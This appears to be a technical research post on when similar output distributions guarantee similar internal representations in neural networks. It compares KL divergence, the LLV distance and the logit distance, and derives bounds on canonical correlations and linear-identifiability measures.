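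Ambiguous contexts thus help fix which labels must be neighbours. A label can have many more neighbours in a space with hundreds of dimensions than on a circle, so each ambiguous context probably rules out fewer arrangements in such a space. No theorem yet establishes how much the arrangement can still vary once a model has matched all the ambiguous contexts of a natural language.

### Rare prompts and ε-non-identifiability

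The idea that a tiny KL divergence can hide an important difference is older than the theorem about embeddings. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) calls a property of a distribution p ε-non-identifiable if another distribution q lacks that property even though KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε.

Reizinger and colleagues use the example of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from a theoretical model by Xie and colleagues (2022), in which each training document comes from one of many hidden processes. A predictor that matches the distribution of these documents exactly will give the right answer once the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues then swap the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers, only after prompts of this form, so that the changed distribution gives the wrong answer. Longer prompts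 of this form are less likely to occur in training documents, so for long enough prompts the KL divergence between the original and changed distributions falls below any chosen ε.

Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 70% and 20%. Swapping these probabilities produces a divergence of (0.7 − 0.2) log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.63 nats, after that prompt. If the prompt occurs once in a million documents, it adds less than a millionth of a nat to the total divergence.

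This differs from the rearranged circle in where the models disagree. Reizinger and colleagues change the likely answers to rare inputs, which have little effect on KL divergence because it averages over inputs. Nielsen and colleagues change the unlikely answers to ordinary inputs, and these also have little effect because KL divergence averages over labels too. Testing two models on unusual prompts would expose the first kind of difference, but finding the second would require comparing the probabilities of labels that neither model would choose.

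Reizinger and colleagues also tested the limiting case, in which the prompts never occur in the training data. They trained a small transformer on strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave it prompts such as "abaa", which break the rule that no a follows a b, and checked whether it still completed them with equal numbers of a's and b's. It did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. They trained two more models with an extra loss term on helpful or misleading examples. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the first model but followed the rule at very different rates. The experiment measured behaviour, not embeddings, but it shows that training can reach different solutions with the same test loss, although the researchers had to use extra data to steer it to them.

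In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) read the 2024 result as evidence that the failure of KL divergence extends beyond representations to other properties of language models. They also propose calling a model's representations ε-nearly identifiable if any two solutions that minimise the loss have representations within ε of each other after a simple transformation, such as a rotation. This definition covers only solutions that minimise the loss exactly. The rearranged models approach the minimum but never reach it, so a near-identifiability result can hold without ruling them out.

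### What a worst case can establish

Nobody trains a model by shuffling labels around a circle, so these pairs may be mathematical curiosities. The theorem shows that they exist among all the models that arbitrarily large networks could represent, but it doesn't involve a training algorithm or estimate how common such pairs are. Every pair of networks that anyone has trained to a small KL divergence could still have nearly the same embeddings up to a linear map.

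But one family of examples is enough to refute a universal claim. We can make the five-label pair's KL divergence as small as we like while its mCCA stays at 0. So no general rule can use KL divergence to set a limit on dissimilarity that shrinks to zero as the divergence does, and no threshold on the divergence, however strict, can guarantee similar representations.

Inferring similar embeddings from similar outputs therefore requires another premise. The premise could restrict the models. In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues described the problematic pairs as corner cases and excluded them by assuming a lower bound on every probability. The premise could also be about training, for example that gradient descent from random starting weights tends to arrange labels in the same way each time. That would need empirical evidence, which a low KL divergence does not provide.

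The retrained Pythia models differ by nearly 0.3 nats per token, more than the 0.21 nats between the five-label pair at ρ = 6. A gap that large cannot rule out even a complete rearrangement of the representations, so any similarity between such models has to be measured directly.

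## Which distances between outputs guarantee similar representations?

A distance between outputs can guarantee similar embeddings only if it counts differences between log-ratios even where both models assign tiny probabilities, which KL divergence does not do. Nielsen and colleagues proposed one such distance, the log-likelihood variance (LLV) distance, in 2025 and a simpler one, the logit distance, in 2026.

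### An error term made of log-probabilities

The LLV distance comes from repeating the identifiability proof without assuming equal outputs. As before, L is the matrix of m shifted unembeddings, so the vector Lᵀf(x) contains the first model's log-ratios, log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)]. Some log-ratios vary much more from input to input than others, so we divide each one by its standard deviation over inputs, ψ(y). We then do the same for the second model and subtract. For label y, the difference is

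e_y(x) = log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] / ψ(y) − log [p′(y | x) / p′(y₀ | x)] / ψ′(y).

Solving for the first model's embedding gives

f(x) = Ã f′(x) + L⁻ᵀ D e(x), with Ã = L⁻ᵀ D D′⁻¹ L′ᵀ,

where D and D′ are diagonal matrices that hold the standard deviations ψ(y) and ψ′(y). This equation holds for any two models that satisfy the diversity condition, however different their outputs are. If the outputs are equal, the error e(x) is zero, D equals D′, and Ã becomes the matrix A of the identifiability theorem. If e(x) is not zero but has the same value on every input, the embeddings still differ only by a linear map and a constant shift. What matters is therefore how much e(x) varies between inputs, and we can calculate that from the log-probabilities alone.

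The LLV distance is the largest of four terms. For the main term, each label's log-probability is divided by ψ(y) in one model and ψ′(y) in the other, and the standard deviation of the difference is computed over inputs. The same is done for the pivot's log-probability, and the main term is the largest resulting value over all the labels considered. Another term swaps the roles of inputs and labels in this calculation, which makes it relevant to the unembeddings. The remaining two terms are the largest differences between the models' scaling factors, one for labels and one for inputs. The guarantee does not use them, but without them the distance would not be a metric. Nielsen and colleagues multiply them by a small constant, 10⁻⁵ in their experiments, so that the other terms dominate.

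For the two models that arrange five labels differently around a circle, the main term is exactly 1 for every ρ. A larger ρ multiplies every log-ratio and its standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels when the log-ratio is divided by its standard deviation. This is also why the LLV distance barely changed in the 2025 simulation.

### The bound on d_SVD

To turn the LLV distance into a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues defined d_SVD, a measure of dissimilarity between two sets of m-dimensional vectors. We rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. We then compute the m × m matrix of covariances between the coordinates of one set and those of the other, and subtract the average of its singular values from 1. The result is 0 if the rescaled vectors differ only by a rotation or reflection, and 1 if no coordinate in one set correlates with any in the other.

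Their theorem states that if the LLV distance is at most ε, then

d_SVD(Lᵀf(x), L′ᵀf′(x)) ≤ 2mε,

and the same limit applies to the corresponding comparison of unembeddings. Multiplying by Lᵀ removes the arbitrary choice of coordinates, so replacing either model with a linearly equivalent one leaves the left side unchanged. As far as the researchers know, this was the first theorem to limit representational dissimilarity by a distance between outputs.

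The theorem requires slightly more than the diversity condition. The label set must contain every label except one, and every choice of m labels from it must give an invertible L. A similar requirement applies to the inputs. The log-ratios must also vary, which excludes models that give two labels equal probabilities on every input.

The bound is very weak for wide models. d_SVD never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2m), which is 0.25 for m = 2 and about 0.00065 for m = 768. At an LLV distance of 0.00065, every log-ratio in one model must have a correlation of at least 0.999999 with its counterpart in the other. Even with m = 2, the networks that Nielsen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 were too far apart for the bound to be informative. They noted that the bound is not tight and conjectured that a better, possibly nonlinear, one exists.

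A short argument does give a better one:

1. The error e_y(x) is the difference between two quantities whose standard deviations are at most ε, so its own standard deviation is at most 2ε.
2. If two variables each have a variance of 1 and their difference has a variance of v, their correlation is 1 − v/2. The correlation between the two models' log-ratios for label y is therefore at least 1 − 2ε².
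3. These correlations are the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix in the definition of d_SVD. The singular values of a square matrix always add up to at least the sum of its diagonal entries, so their average is at least 1 − 2ε².

Hence d_SVD ≤ 2ε², which is informative at any width when ε is below about 0.71. For ε = 0.1 and m = 768, the original bound is 154 and the new bound is 0.02. The new bound would still be uninformative for the CIFAR-10 networks, since the pair the paper describes in detail had an LLV distance of about 1.55.

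The more lasting limitation is that d_SVD uses the vectors Lᵀf(x), which are log-ratios, so the theorem compares one set of outputs with another. It has consequences for embeddings because L is invertible, but a direction that varies a lot in the embedding may vary very little after multiplication by Lᵀ.

Suppose m = 2 and the two standardised log-ratios have a correlation of 0.9 within each model. Their sum then accounts for 95% of the variance and their difference for 5%. If two models agree exactly on the sum but have unrelated differences, d_SVD is only 0.05, but mCCA is 0.5 because the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. A guarantee on mCCA must therefore take into account how much the outputs vary in each direction.

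### The logit distance

The paper that Nielsen and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning drops the standardisation. If u(x) is the vector of a model's k centred logits on input x, the logit distance is the root mean squared distance between the two models' vectors:

d_logit² = average over x of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

In the toy example "She fed the", the centred logits for "cat", "dog" and "car" are 2, 1 and −3 in the first model and 1.71, 0.83 and −2.54 in the second. The squared differences are 0.084, 0.029 and 0.213. The distance on this input is the square root of their sum, √0.326 ≈ 0.57. "Car" contributes 65% of the squared distance, although the first model gives it a probability of 0.5%.

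Nielsen and colleagues show that the same number comes directly from the probabilities:

‖u(x) − u′(x)‖² = (1/2k) Σ_y Σ_z (log [p(y | x) / p(z | x)] − log [p′(y | x) / p′(z | x)])²

This is the square of the Aitchison distance, a standard tool in compositional data analysis, the branch of statistics for shares of a whole, such as the percentages of different minerals in a rock. Since the shares must add up to 100%, analysts work with the ratios between them.

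The logit distance does not weight log-ratios by probability, so every pair of labels counts equally. Suppose two models differ only in that one doubles a label's probability relative to every other label. The logit distance between them is the same whether the label's original probability was one in ten or one in a billion, but the KL divergence is nearly zero in the second case.

Unlike KL divergence, the logit distance is a metric. It is symmetric, and it is zero only if the two models give the same probabilities on all inputs except a set with probability zero. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, so if two models are each within a distance d of a third, they are within 2d of each other. The distance can be infinite if the logits are unbounded, but it is finite if all the probabilities stay above some positive constant.

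In the five-label example, the logit distance is √5 ρ, so it rises from about 13 to 40 as ρ grows from 6 to 18, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. A small logit distance always implies a small KL divergence, but the converse needs an extra assumption, such as a lower bound on the probabilities.

Giving every label equal weight makes the distance sensitive to very unlikely labels. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens that are almost impossible in any given context, and training does little to constrain their exact probabilities. If each of 50,000 logits differed by 0.1, the squared distance would be 500. Nielsen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because unlikely labels may contain information about the structure of the representations but may also contain noise.

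### From logits to canonical correlations

Whether a squared distance of 500 is large depends on how much the logits vary. We measure this variation with the covariance matrix of the first model's centred logits over inputs. The matrix is k × k but has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μₘ, because the logits come from an m-dimensional embedding. The largest, μ₁, is the variance of the logits in their most variable direction, and μₘ is the variance in the least variable direction that the model uses. The eigenvalues depend only on the logits, so changing coordinates in the embedding space does not affect them.

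If ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … ≥ ρₘ are the canonical correlations between the two models' embeddings, then

Σ (1 − ρᵢ²) μᵢ ≤ d_logit², summed over i from 1 to m.

The same inequality holds for the canonical correlations between the two models' unembeddings. Each term is the share of a direction that the models do not have in common, multiplied by an amount of logit variance. Two models with a small logit distance can therefore differ substantially only in directions where the logits vary little.

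The proof in Nielsen and colleagues uses linear regression. Let G and G′ be the m × k matrices whose columns are the centred unembeddings, so that u(x) = Gᵀf(x). We fit G as closely as possible by a linear transformation of G′, using least squares:

G = B G′ + R

Here B is the fitted matrix and R is the residual, the part of the first model's unembeddings that no linear map can obtain from the second model's. Substituting this into the difference between the logits gives

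u(x) − u′(x) = Rᵀf(x) + G′ᵀ(Bᵀf(x) − f′(x)).

A least-squares residual is always uncorrelated with the variables used for the fit, which in this case means that R G′ᵀ = 0. The two terms on the right are therefore at right angles, and by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add:

‖u(x) − u′(x)‖² = ‖Rᵀf(x)‖² + ‖G′ᵀ(Bᵀf(x) − f′(x))‖²

Some choice of the second model's embedding f′(x) makes the last term zero, but no choice reduces the first term. So if the two models' unembeddings are not linearly related, their logits must differ.

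We now express the residual in terms of canonical correlations. If we first transform the unembeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, the regression leaves a fraction 1 − ρᵢ² of the variance unexplained in the i-th canonical direction. The average of ‖Rᵀf(x)‖² combines these fractions with the eigenvalues μᵢ. How they are paired depends on the models, but von Neumann's trace inequality shows that the total is smallest when the smallest fraction is paired with the largest eigenvalue, which gives the sum in the theorem. For the embeddings, we regress f(x) on f′(x) and follow the same steps, except that the two terms are at right angles only on average over inputs.

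Two simplifications turn the inequality into a bound on mCCA. We replace every eigenvalue by the smallest one and use the fact that a correlation between 0 and 1 is never less than its square:

mCCA ≥ 1 − d_logit² / (m μₘ)

If the logit distance is zero, the bound gives an mCCA of 1, as the identifiability theorem implies. The bound holds only if μₘ is positive, so it does not cover a model with a constant bias coordinate, whose logits vary in at most m − 1 directions. For such models, the 2026 paper has a version of the first inequality that uses correlations computed without subtracting averages. That version also applies to models of different widths, so it sets a minimum width for a student network that reproduces a teacher's logits.

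### The same distance with different guarantees

Suppose that m = 2 and that the squared logit distance between two models is 0.1. If the first model's eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the bound is

mCCA ≥ 1 − 0.1 / (2 × 1) = 0.95.

If the eigenvalues are instead 4 and 0.05, the bound becomes

mCCA ≥ 1 − 0.1 / (2 × 0.05) = 0,

which is no guarantee at all. The inequality with separate eigenvalues is still useful, because it requires 4(1 − ρ₁²) to be at most 0.1. The top canonical correlation must therefore be at least 0.987, although the other one could be zero.

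A pair of models with these numbers is easy to construct. The second model keeps the first model's unembeddings and the strong coordinate of its embedding, but replaces the weak coordinate with an unrelated function of the input that makes the logits vary by the same amount. The squared logit distance is then 0.1, with 0.05 from the lost variation and 0.05 from the variation that replaced it. The canonical correlations between the embeddings are 1 and 0, so mCCA is 0.5.

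The weak direction accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the logits, so losing it may hardly affect the predictions. The loss could matter much more to an interpretability researcher, because a linear probe can multiply a weak coordinate by a large weight. A property recorded only in that coordinate could therefore be easy to detect in one model and absent from the other.

We can also write the bound in terms of the total variance of the logits, T, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. The ratio d_logit²/(m μₘ) equals d_logit²/T multiplied by the average eigenvalue and divided by the smallest one. If the logits varied equally in all directions, a d_logit² equal to 10% of T would guarantee an mCCA of at least 0.9. If the weakest direction had a thousandth of the average variance, the same guarantee would require d_logit² to be at most 0.01% of T. Researchers who report the logit distance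 should therefore also report the eigenvalues, because the bound depends on both.

For the rearranged circle, both eigenvalues are 1.25ρ² and the squared distance is 5ρ², so the bound is −1 for every ρ. A bound of −1 guarantees no similarity, which is consistent with this pair's mCCA of 0.

### Measuring linear equivalence itself

Even a perfect mCCA on both the embeddings and the unembeddings does not establish linear equivalence, as the earlier pair of models with opposite rotations shows. Linear equivalence also requires the two maps, fitted separately, to be inverse transposes of each other. If B is the fitted map for the unembeddings, as above, and B̃ is the one for the embeddings, then BᵀB̃ must be the identity matrix. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this holds when the logit distance is zero. They also show that no useful limit on the size of BᵀB̃ is possible when the distance is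 positive. Unless this product is exactly a multiple of the identity, changing coordinates in the second model can make the entries of BᵀB̃ arbitrarily large without changing any output.

A weaker guarantee is that applying BᵀB̃ to the second model's embeddings changes its logits by at most d_logit in root mean square. The two fitted maps therefore nearly cancel in their effect on the logits, even if BᵀB̃ is not close to the identity.

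The linear identifiability dissimilarity, d_rep, avoids separate fits. It takes the map from the unembeddings and tests it on the embeddings. For a pivot and a set J of m other labels, let L_J and L′_J be the two models' matrices of shifted unembeddings. The identifiability proof gives the matrix A_J = L_J⁻ᵀ L′_Jᵀ. Unless the outputs are equal, different choices of labels can give different matrices, so the definition averages over all of them:

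d_rep² = average over pivots, label sets J and inputs x of ‖f(x) − A_J f′(x)‖²

For the two models with opposite 45-degree rotations, the formula gives an A_J that rotates by another 45 degrees in the wrong direction. The predicted embedding is at right angles to the true one. The embeddings have a length of about 5, so d_rep is about 7.

The definition requires L_J to be invertible for every choice of pivot and m labels, a condition called general position. This is stronger than diversity, which requires L_J to be invertible for at least one choice. Under general position, d_rep is zero exactly when the two models have equal outputs, and therefore exactly when they are linearly equivalent.

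The bound on d_rep follows from one line of algebra. Multiplying the error by L_Jᵀ gives

L_Jᵀ(f(x) − A_J f′(x)) = L_Jᵀf(x) − L′_Jᵀf′(x).

The right side is the difference between the two models' log-ratios for the labels in J. Averaged over all pivots and label sets, its squared length is 2m/(k − 1) times ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖². On the left, multiplying by L_Jᵀ cannot shrink a vector by more than the smallest singular value of L_J. If σ_min is the smallest singular value of any L_J, then

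d_rep ≤ √(2m / (k − 1)) × d_logit / σ_min.

The largest singular value gives a lower bound in the same way. For a fixed reference model (f, g), a small logit distance therefore implies a small d_rep, and vice versa. The converse does not hold for mCCA.

In the five-label example with embeddings of length 1, the formula gives d_rep = √3.5, or about 1.87. The upper bound is 3.66, about twice the true value. Neither number depends on ρ, because the logit distance and the singular values grow at the same rate.

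### Large vocabularies

The five-label example has only 30 combinations of a pivot and two other labels, but the image classifiers, with 100 classes and 50 dimensions, have about 5 × 10²⁸ label sets for each pivot. Nielsen and colleagues sampled 200 of these sets per pivot and argued that the sample was almost certain to include each class at least once. For a language model with 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, the number of sets per pivot has more than 1,700 digits. Choosing a different pivot from the same m + 1 labels does not change the matrix A_J, but this reduces the number of distinct matrices only by a factor of m + 1.

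A sample of sets that includes every label can still give a poor estimate of the average. If the shifted unembeddings in a set are nearly linearly dependent, L_J is close to singular, and its inverse can turn a small difference in log-ratios into a large error. A few such sets could dominate the average, and a small sample would usually miss them. For example, if the entries of a square matrix are independent draws from a normal distribution, the average of 1/σ² is infinite, where σ is the matrix's smallest singular value. Trained unembeddings are not random draws, so researchers would have to repeat the estimate with different samples to check that it is stable.

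Finding σ_min is harder still because it is the minimum over all the sets. A random sample can only overestimate it, which makes the bound on d_rep look stronger than it is. In a large vocabulary, two tokens with almost identical unembeddings are enough to make σ_min very small, since some label sets contain both. The bound may then be useless even if most choices of labels give accurate maps.

The bound on mCCA is much easier to calculate at this scale. It involves no label sets, and its eigenvalues can be computed from an m × m matrix, because GGᵀ multiplied by the covariance matrix of the embeddings has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix of the logits. This makes it the more practical bound for a language model, although mCCA is the less complete measure.

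### The scale of the reference model

The value of d_rep also depends on the arbitrary scale of the first model's embeddings. Multiplying these embeddings by 10 and dividing the model's unembeddings by 10 leaves its outputs unchanged, but makes both f(x) and A_J f′(x) ten times as long, so d_rep is ten times as large. The bound grows by the same factor because σ_min falls to a tenth of its previous value. Rescaling the second model has no effect because A_J compensates. Swapping the two models generally changes d_rep.

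This makes values of d_rep hard to compare when the reference changes, though it doesn't affect comparisons of several models with one fixed reference, or the theorem that d_rep is zero exactly for linearly equivalent models. Nielsen and colleagues trained two groups of image classifiers to copy teachers' logits, using slightly different loss functions. The two groups had almost the same average logit distance from the teachers (17.0 and 17.1) and almost the same mCCA (0.77 and 0.76), but d_rep was 4.56 in one group and 0.66 in the other.

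The researchers suggest that the unembeddings in the group with the higher d_rep may lead to smaller singular values. Only the reference model's unembeddings enter A_J through an inverse, so this explanation works only if the students were the reference models. In that case, a difference in the overall scale of the students' embeddings could also produce the gap, even if both groups' representations matched the teachers' equally well.

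A simple correction would be to transform the reference model's embeddings before calculating d_rep, so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, and to apply the matching inverse transformation to the unembeddings. Every linearly equivalent version of the reference model would then give the same value, because the transformed versions could differ only by a rotation or reflection, which does not change lengths.

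### The three distances compared

The logit distance averages over inputs, as KL divergence does, so it can be small even when two models represent rare prompts differently. The two distances differ mainly in how they treat labels.

| Distance | What it weights | What a small value guarantees | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Each label's log-ratio between the models by the label's probability in the first model; inputs by frequency | No limit on representational dissimilarity by itself | A guarantee needs a further premise, such as a probability floor |
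| LLV distance, ε | Standardised log-probabilities, regardless of how likely each label is; the worst label or chosen input sets the value | d_SVD ≤ 2mε, and by the correlation argument d_SVD ≤ 2ε² | Equal widths; log-ratios that vary; for the published bound, also invertible matrices for all choices from the chosen inputs and from all labels but one |
| Logit distance, d | All pairs of labels equally; inputs by frequency | mCCA ≥ 1 − d²/(m μₘ) | Equal widths; embeddings and unembeddings that vary in all m dimensions |
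| Logit distance, d | As above | d_rep ≤ √(2m/(k − 1)) × d/σ_min | Equal widths; general position in both models |

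## When is a small KL divergence enough after all?

Two models can have a tiny KL divergence and very different logits only if some labels have extremely low probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2026 that if both models always give every label a probability of at least some positive number τ, the probability floor, then the KL divergence bounds the logit distance, which in turn bounds the difference between the representations. For a language model, however, the bound is very loose.

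### The two inequalities

For any two models with the same labels,

d_logit² ≥ 2 d_KL.

If both models also have a probability floor τ < 1/3, then

d_logit² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × d_KL.

With four or more labels, τ is always below 1/3, because k probabilities that sum to 1 cannot all exceed 1/k.

The first inequality follows from the shape of log Z, the logarithm of the sum by which the softmax divides. As a function of the logits, log Z is a convex surface, and the KL divergence on an input is the height of this surface at u′(x) above its tangent plane at u(x). The height depends on how sharply the surface curves. Its curvature in a given direction is the variance of that direction's entries under the model's probabilities, which is at most 1 for a direction of length 1. The height is therefore at most half the squared distance between u(x) and u′(x). (The variance is in fact at most 1/2,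 so the 2 in the inequality could be a 4.)

The second inequality takes four steps. Write r for the ratio p(y | x) / p′(y | x).

1. The KL divergence on an input equals Σ p′(y | x)(r log r − r + 1), because the added terms cancel when we sum over labels. In this form, no label's term is negative.
2. The floor guarantees that r is at least τ, and for every such r, (log r)² ≤ 4 (log τ)² (r log r − r + 1).
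3. Since p′(y | x) is at least τ, multiplying a term by p′(y | x)/τ cannot shrink it. Summing over labels gives Σ (log r)² ≤ (4 (log τ)²/τ) × KL.
4. The difference between the centred logits is log r minus its average over labels. Subtracting an average never increases a sum of squares, so the same limit holds for ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖².

A Taylor expansion gives a better bound. If a = log p(y | x) and b = log p′(y | x), the label's term in step 1 is eᵇ − eᵃ − eᵃ(b − a). By Taylor's theorem this equals ½eᶜ(b − a)² for some c between a and b. Since eᶜ lies between the two probabilities, it is at least τ, and summing over labels gives

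d_logit² ≤ (2/τ) × d_KL.

In the toy example "She fed the", the lowest probability is 0.49% and the KL divergence is 0.003 nats. The published inequality gives an upper bound of about 70 on the squared logit distance, and the Taylor version gives about 1.2. The actual squared distance is 0.33.

### The numbers for a vocabulary of 50,000

With 50,000 tokens, the floor can be at most 1/50,000, and it reaches that value only if both models give every token the same probability on every input. Even then, the published factor is 4 × (10.82)² × 50,000, or about 23 million. To guarantee a squared logit distance below 1, the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004 nats. Lower floors are much worse:

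| Floor τ | KL needed, published bound | KL needed, Taylor version |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

A squared distance of 1 is a strict target for 50,000 logits. If we allowed each logit to differ by 0.1, every threshold in the table would be 500 times higher. Even then, the Taylor version would require a KL divergence below 0.005 nats at the largest possible floor, 1/50,000. The retrained Pythia models are about 0.3 nats per token apart, and their floors are certainly lower than 1/50,000 because they don't assign every token the same probability.

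A small KL divergence is more likely to be enough when the label set is small. With 100 classes and a floor of 0.001, the Taylor version guarantees a squared logit distance below 1 when the KL divergence is below 0.0005 nats. An image classifier that copies another closely could plausibly meet that condition.

### From the logit distance to the representations

Combining the Taylor version with the bound on mCCA from the logit distance gives

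mCCA ≥ 1 − 2 d_KL / (τ m μₘ),

where μₘ is again the variance of the first model's logits in their least variable direction. A floor is therefore not enough by itself. The logits must also vary enough for the KL divergence to be small in comparison.

The five-label circle shows why if we shrink its radius ρ instead of increasing it. At ρ = 0.1, both models give every label a probability between 18% and 22%, so the floor is close to its maximum of 20%. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats, yet mCCA is still exactly 0. The models agree because both output nearly uniform distributions, which their arrangements of the labels hardly affect. Here μₘ is 0.0125, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

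Nielsen and colleagues also state the consequence for d_rep, the direct measure of distance from linear equivalence. For models in general position,

d_rep ≤ √(2m/(k − 1)) × (2 |log τ| / √τ) × √d_KL / σ_min.

With 768 dimensions, 50,000 tokens and the largest possible floor, the right side is about 850 √d_KL / σ_min. Because of the square root, halving this limit requires cutting the KL divergence to a quarter of its value.

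### Why the 1/τ cannot be removed

The loose factor might seem to be a weakness of the proof, but most of it is unavoidable. Nielsen and colleagues give the example of two distributions over two outcomes:

p = (2τ, 1 − 2τ) and q = (τ, 1 − τ)

The first outcome is twice as likely under p as under q, so the squared gap between its log-probabilities is (log 2)², or about 0.48, for every τ. The KL divergence from p to q is at most 2τ log 2, and for small τ it is about 0.39τ. The ratio of the squared gap to the divergence therefore grows in proportion to 1/τ as τ shrinks, and any valid bound has to allow for that growth.

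The Taylor version shows that the published bound does not need its factor of (log τ)², which the example does not settle. For a large vocabulary, the constant 2 is nearly the best possible, as we can see by changing one token's probability from τ to 1.01τ and keeping the ratios between all the others fixed.

Reversing the KL divergence or using a symmetric alternative does not help either. The KL divergence from q to p is about 0.31τ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from p and q to their midpoint, is about 0.085τ. Like the KL divergence from p to q, both weight a label's log-ratio by probabilities of order τ, so all three shrink with τ while the gap stays the same.

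### When only one model has a floor

If only the first model has a floor, Nielsen and colleagues prove a weaker bound for each input x:

‖u(x) − u′(x)‖² ≤ (12 (log τ)² / τ) × KL + (9/τ²) × KL²

The squared term is necessary. If the first model gives a label probability τ and the second gives it a much smaller probability δ, the squared gap grows like (log δ)² as δ shrinks, but the KL divergence grows only like τ |log δ|.

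This bound does not hold for averages over inputs, because the average of KL² can be large when the average of KL is small. Suppose there are two labels and the first model always gives each of them 50%. The second model does the same except on one input in a million, where it gives the first label a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The average KL divergence is about 0.0005 nats and the average squared logit distance is 0.5. If the exception is instead one input in a hundred million and the probability there is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, the average KL divergence stays the same but the average squared logit distance rises to 50.

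The floor must also apply to the first model, whose probabilities weight the KL divergence. If only the second model has a floor, the first can give a label a probability of almost zero where the second gives it τ. The divergence is then only about τ, but the gap in log-probability can be arbitrarily large. When a student learns to copy a teacher by minimising the usual KL divergence, the teacher is the first model.

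### A floor is a limit on the length of the vectors

Nielsen and colleagues show that, under the diversity condition, a model has a probability floor exactly when its embeddings and unembeddings have bounded lengths. In one direction, if no embedding is longer than B and no unembedding is longer than G, every logit lies between −BG and BG, and hence

p(y | x) ≥ exp(−2BG) / k.

For the other direction, the diversity condition guarantees that whichever way an embedding f(x) points, some pair of unembeddings differs by at least a fixed amount α along it. The less favoured label of that pair then has probability at most exp(−α‖f(x)‖). If every label has probability at least τ, the embedding's length can be at most log(1/τ)/α.

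A floor therefore also limits the radius ρ of the rearranged circle. For example, a floor of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ limits ρ to about 12, so making the models more confident cannot reduce the divergence below 0.0067 nats.

### Which training choices raise the floor?

Nielsen and colleagues assume a floor and do not study how training could produce one. The claims below are inferred from the inequalities and the link between floors and vector lengths, not from experiments.

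Label smoothing is the most direct way to set a floor on the probabilities. It takes a share s of the correct label's target probability, which is normally 1, and spreads it evenly over all k labels. A model that matched these targets exactly would give every label a probability of at least s/k. With s = 0.1 and 50,000 tokens, this floor is 2 × 10⁻⁶, the value in the second row of the table above.

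Real models may not be able to match the targets. If we apply 10% smoothing to the five-label circle, the smoothed loss is lowest at ρ ≈ 3.6. The target for each wrong label is 2%, but the least likely label gets only about 0.1%, because two dimensions are too few to keep all the wrong labels equally likely. Both arrangements of the labels still have the same loss, since smoothing treats all wrong labels alike. But the KL divergence between them is now about 0.56 nats, so a small KL divergence would rule out this rearrangement. Label smoothing makes the difference between these two models detectable from the KL divergence, but it doesn't make them more similar.

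Weight decay penalises large weights during training. The unembeddings are weights, so it shortens them directly and discourages the growth in ρ that the counterexample needs. The guaranteed lower bound on token probabilities can still be tiny. If a normalisation layer gives every 768-dimensional embedding a length of √768, about 28, and no unembedding is longer than 1, the formula gives a lower bound of only about 10⁻²⁹ for 50,000 tokens. The actual lowest probability could be much higher, but one would have to measure it.

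Temperature is the number T by which we divide all the logits before the softmax. A fixed temperature during training need not change the floor, because the network can learn logits that are T times as large. Raising T after training does flatten the probabilities, and it gives a useful way to compare two finished models. When T is large, all labels become almost equally likely, and the KL divergence at that temperature approaches

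KL_T ≈ ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖² / (2kT²).

So at a high enough temperature, the KL divergence measures the logit distance. In the toy example, 2kT² × KL_T is 0.02 at T = 1 and 0.28 at T = 10, while the squared logit distance is 0.33. The embeddings do not change with T. Like the logit distance, the KL divergence at high temperature is sensitive to noise in the unlikely labels.

### Near-identifiability: equal outputs and gentle upper layers

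Nelson and colleagues take a different approach, keeping the outputs equal and studying how much an earlier layer can still vary. Under their notion of near-identifiability, they compare only exact minimisers of the loss. They divide a network into an encoder, which computes the representation of interest, and a decoder, which contains all later layers. The decoder's layers can be nonlinear, so the theorem can cover the middle of a network.

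Their main assumption is that the decoder nearly preserves distances. For two nearby representations, the distance between the decoder's outputs may be at most 1 + L times the original distance, and at least the original distance divided by 1 + L. If the loss also determines the network's outputs uniquely, then the representations of any two minimisers agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

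ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on L. If L = 0, the match is exact. The error grows quickly at first. An L of 0.01 already gives √(2L + L²) = 0.14, and an L of 0.1 gives 0.46.

The proof links the two models through their shared outputs. It applies one model's decoder to its representation of an input, then applies the inverse of the other model's decoder to get the other model's representation of the same input. Both decoders nearly preserve distances, so the combined map does too. Theorems on approximate isometries then show that this map must be close to a rigid motion.

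Nelson and colleagues tested the relation on small autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, using images of handwritten digits. They varied how much each layer could distort distances and trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights. Pairs whose decoders distorted distances less had more similar representations after the best rigid transformation aligned them.

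The theorem covers next-token models, including their intermediate layers, but it does not show that a small KL divergence is enough for similar representations. It assumes that the models' outputs are exactly equal, and its error ε comes from distortion in the decoder. Nelson and colleagues explicitly leave out imperfect optimisation and finite data. For next-token models, they also require every token to have a positive probability in the data on almost every input. These probabilities can be arbitrarily small, but the requirement still excludes the case in which each input has one correct label and the loss has no minimiser.

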